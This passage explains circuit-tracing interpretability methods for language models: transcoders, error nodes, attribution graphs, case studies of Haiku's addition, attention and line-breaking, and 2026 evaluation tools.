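To study one prompt, researchers correct the stand-in so that it matches the original model. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each position, and hold those proportions fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations. Then they measure the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as a constant, called an error node. If an MLP layer's output is 10 in some direction and the transcoder's is 8, the error node adds 2.

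The corrected stand-in reproduces every logit exactly because its error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. It would do so even if the transcoder always returned zero, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

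where a_s is how active the source feature is and w is a fixed weight for this prompt. The influences on a feature add up, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature with a threshold of 2 receives 4 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and −0.5 from error nodes. The total is 3.5 + 1, or 4.5, so the feature is active, and most of the credit goes to "Dallas".

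The network of these influences is called an attribution graph. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

### What each step leaves out

| Step | What stays a black box |
|---|---|
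| Replace the MLP layers | How the original neurons produce their outputs |
| Hold attention fixed | Why each head attended where it did |
| Add the errors back | What the errors contain and what caused them |
| Trace influence between features | The role of inactive features, and what would happen on other prompts |
| Prune and group | What the discarded features contribute |

In the graph, a feature's many inputs add up because Ameisen and colleagues designed the stand-in to work this way. This makes it look easy to say how the inputs combine, but the original layer may combine them differently. A single connection in the graph can also pool the effects of many attention heads.

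Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the words of the prompt. If an answer depends on a chain of three steps and each step gets 10 per cent of its input from error nodes, completeness is 90 per cent but the replacement score is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. On one representative prompt, the 18-layer model's graph scored 80 per cent for completeness and 61 per cent for replacement.

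Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they add that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

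### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" correctly, and its graph has two main routes to the answer. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the routes give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

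Addition is a good test because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature was active. This corrected some of the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought the feature for the pair 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by reversing features in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the final-digit route but left the rough one mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is the right size but has the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They advise against reading much into the exact digits.

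Lindsey and colleagues also tested the feature for 6 and 9 on academic citations, which gives stronger evidence for its role than another sum would. The feature is active when Haiku predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

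When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure.

### Where the addition account stops

The pair features work like entries in a lookup table. The graph shows that 6 and 9 lead to 5 but contains no further explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say the model has memorised the single-digit addition table, as many people do.

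Ameisen and colleagues can explain why some intermediate step is necessary. Suppose a feature receives p(x) from the first number and q(y) from the second, and is active when the total exceeds T. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

$$p(1)+q(4)>T \quad\text{and}\quad p(2)+q(3)>T.$$

Adding these and regrouping gives

$$[p(1)+q(3)]+[p(2)+q(4)]>2T,$$

so at least one bracket exceeds T. The feature must then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have the wrong sums. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the same argument applies to a neuron that adds its inputs and applies a threshold.

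This doesn't prove that the intermediate step has to be a table. The small modular addition network instead uses neurons whose phases are spread around a circle. Language models may do something similar. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly by size and partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these parts preserved much of the models' ability to add, which is consistent with a clock algorithm for each remainder. Nikankin and colleagues had studied individual neurons instead and described a "bag of heuristics", rough rules that together favour the right answer.

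Ameisen and colleagues consider their graph broadly compatible with both the heuristic and clock explanations. It contains the heuristics and adds the connections between them. Many of its features also resemble precise and imprecise versions of the clock, although a feature for numbers that start with 95 does not fit a description in terms of waves.

Whether the account should stop at the table depends on how Haiku does the computation. There may be nothing shorter to find if Haiku has memorised the 100 pairs of digits separately. But if it rotates a point around a circle with ten positions, one rule would replace all 100 entries, and the table could be explained further. The graph can't show which is right, because the transcoder reproduces the outputs of the MLP layers but can split up the computation differently.

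### Opening attention

A graph that freezes attention can't explain why a head attends where it does, which is the interesting part of many answers. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the first graph's only explanation was that "Sally" appears earlier. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a way to explain where heads attend.

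A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by computing a score from two vectors, x_q at the current position and x_k at the earlier one:

$$\text{score}=x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k.$$

If each vector is a sum of features, multiplying the vectors gives one term for every pair of features. For "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", two pairs matter at the position of "Sue". The feature "Mary" matches "comes after Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" matches itself. The other pairings of these features contribute little.

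For "Aunt Sally", the new detail supported the familiar account of induction heads and made it more specific. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name, and later heads attend to such names, or to any name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the mark from the attention scores, Haiku predicted other typical names for aunts. To get this result, they had to alter 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, partly because other heads compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

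Two published guesses also held up. The first concerned how Haiku gets from "petit" (small) to "grand" (big) when asked in French for the opposite. Lindsey and colleagues could not see this step because it happens in attention. Kamath and colleagues traced it to a limited set of heads that respond to features for "opposite". Suppressing those features made the model offer synonyms of "petit" instead. The second guess was that in multiple-choice questions, heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option changed the answer. But error nodes hid how the model works out which option is correct, so that part of the choice remains unexplained.

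When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses one set of heads that responds when "banana" and the stated colour fit together, and another that responds when they clash. Kamath and colleagues had initially guessed that the model recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads help to check "18+5=23", apparently without the model first computing 23. The account of 36 + 59 therefore doesn't carry over to questions about whether a sum is right.

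To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer. This makes influence through the MLP layers nonlinear, so the explanation of those layers may hold only very close to the prompt in question. Their method also explains each position's score separately, so researchers still have to work out by hand why one position scored higher than the others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores in a similar way and reports how much of each score remains unexplained.

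### How a model knows when to break a line

When a document limits the length of its lines, a language model that predicts the next word must also predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025. In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word needs ten, including its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so the line has to break.

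The attribution graph showed, in outline, that some features track the number of characters so far and others track the width of earlier lines. Together they activate features for the remaining space, which combine with features for the next word to predict a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues then noticed that the ten character-count features overlap, so two are usually active at a time. The features mark points along a single continuous curve that twists through about six dimensions. Line width has a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed distance.

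A simplified version with circles shows why this helps. Put the line width w at the angle kw and the current count c at the angle kc. A head that rotates the second point by kε and compares the two gets

$$\cos k(w-c-\varepsilon),$$

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. One head is not enough. The first of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but others with different offsets tell them apart, much as several circles together identify the right answer in modular addition.

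This confirmed the graph's outline and replaced its features with curves. The features had described the model correctly but in fragments, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding so many pieces a "complexity tax". They still needed the features to find the curves. Their earlier attempts without a graph had failed, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. A straight-line fit could also have misled them, since it predicts the character count very well (R² of 0.985) even though the model stores the count on a curve.

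They tested the curves by changing the count in those six dimensions, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also found that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly came from code.

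Parts of the process remain unexplained, including how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, and how it chooses the next word. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, found similar features for position but also found that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

### The same output by another route

A replacement for a layer can match the layer's outputs and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original layer.

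They give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as a possible example. Transcoders that each cover a single layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model has the longer chain.

The main safeguard is to change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. These tests are weaker than they look because, with attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost guaranteed to appear, so only the later effects test the graph. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push a feature well below zero to change the model's answer.

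Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the corrected stand-in and in the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so better outputs do not guarantee a better account of the mechanism.

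Predictions from attribution graphs also become less reliable as texts get longer. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared predicted and observed effects in 36,000 interventions, using graphs from three related methods. The predicted effects nearly always had the right sign, but their sizes became less accurate as conversations grew from two turns to six.

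### Tools and evaluations in 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can also build these graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) introduced an open library for tracing and testing circuits. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added one for training cross-layer transcoders, and its graphs score about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended the method to an image generator. With all 32 MLP layers replaced and no error terms, the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail. According to an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, such tools are imperfect but already good enough for many important questions.

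How well a replacement matches the original model depends heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights gave the same next word 98.7 per cent of the time on the study's prompts. The figure in Anthropic's test was 50 per cent, but Anthropic had deliberately left out easy words.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how error nodes can hide a change in a model. The researchers edited a single fact in the model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Someone who looked only at completeness could have missed that the transcoder no longer described how the model answered those prompts.

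An error node corrects the stand-in for a single prompt. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead prove a limit on how far the stand-in's output can differ from the original's across a whole region of inputs, such as every version of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. For GPT-2, this limit was substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to lower the limit reduced it by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of this instability comes from the model itself, whose prediction changed 21 per cent of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym.

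Another approach compares slopes as well as outputs. At x = 1, x and x² have the same value, but their slopes are 1 and 2. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal to penalise differences in slope during training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured slopes in existing transcoders for open models. The features that matched the original layer's slopes were mostly close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies often account for about half of all feature activity. The remaining features fitted the slopes poorly and varied more between training runs with different random starts.

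Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple correction to their combined output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Transcoders were still much better at isolating narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. But a graph that relies on features with no matching neuron needs more support from interventions, because those features may belong to the transcoder rather than the model. Circuit tracing's designers set aside the original neurons as too hard to read, but these neurons may be easier to use in explanations than the designers assumed.
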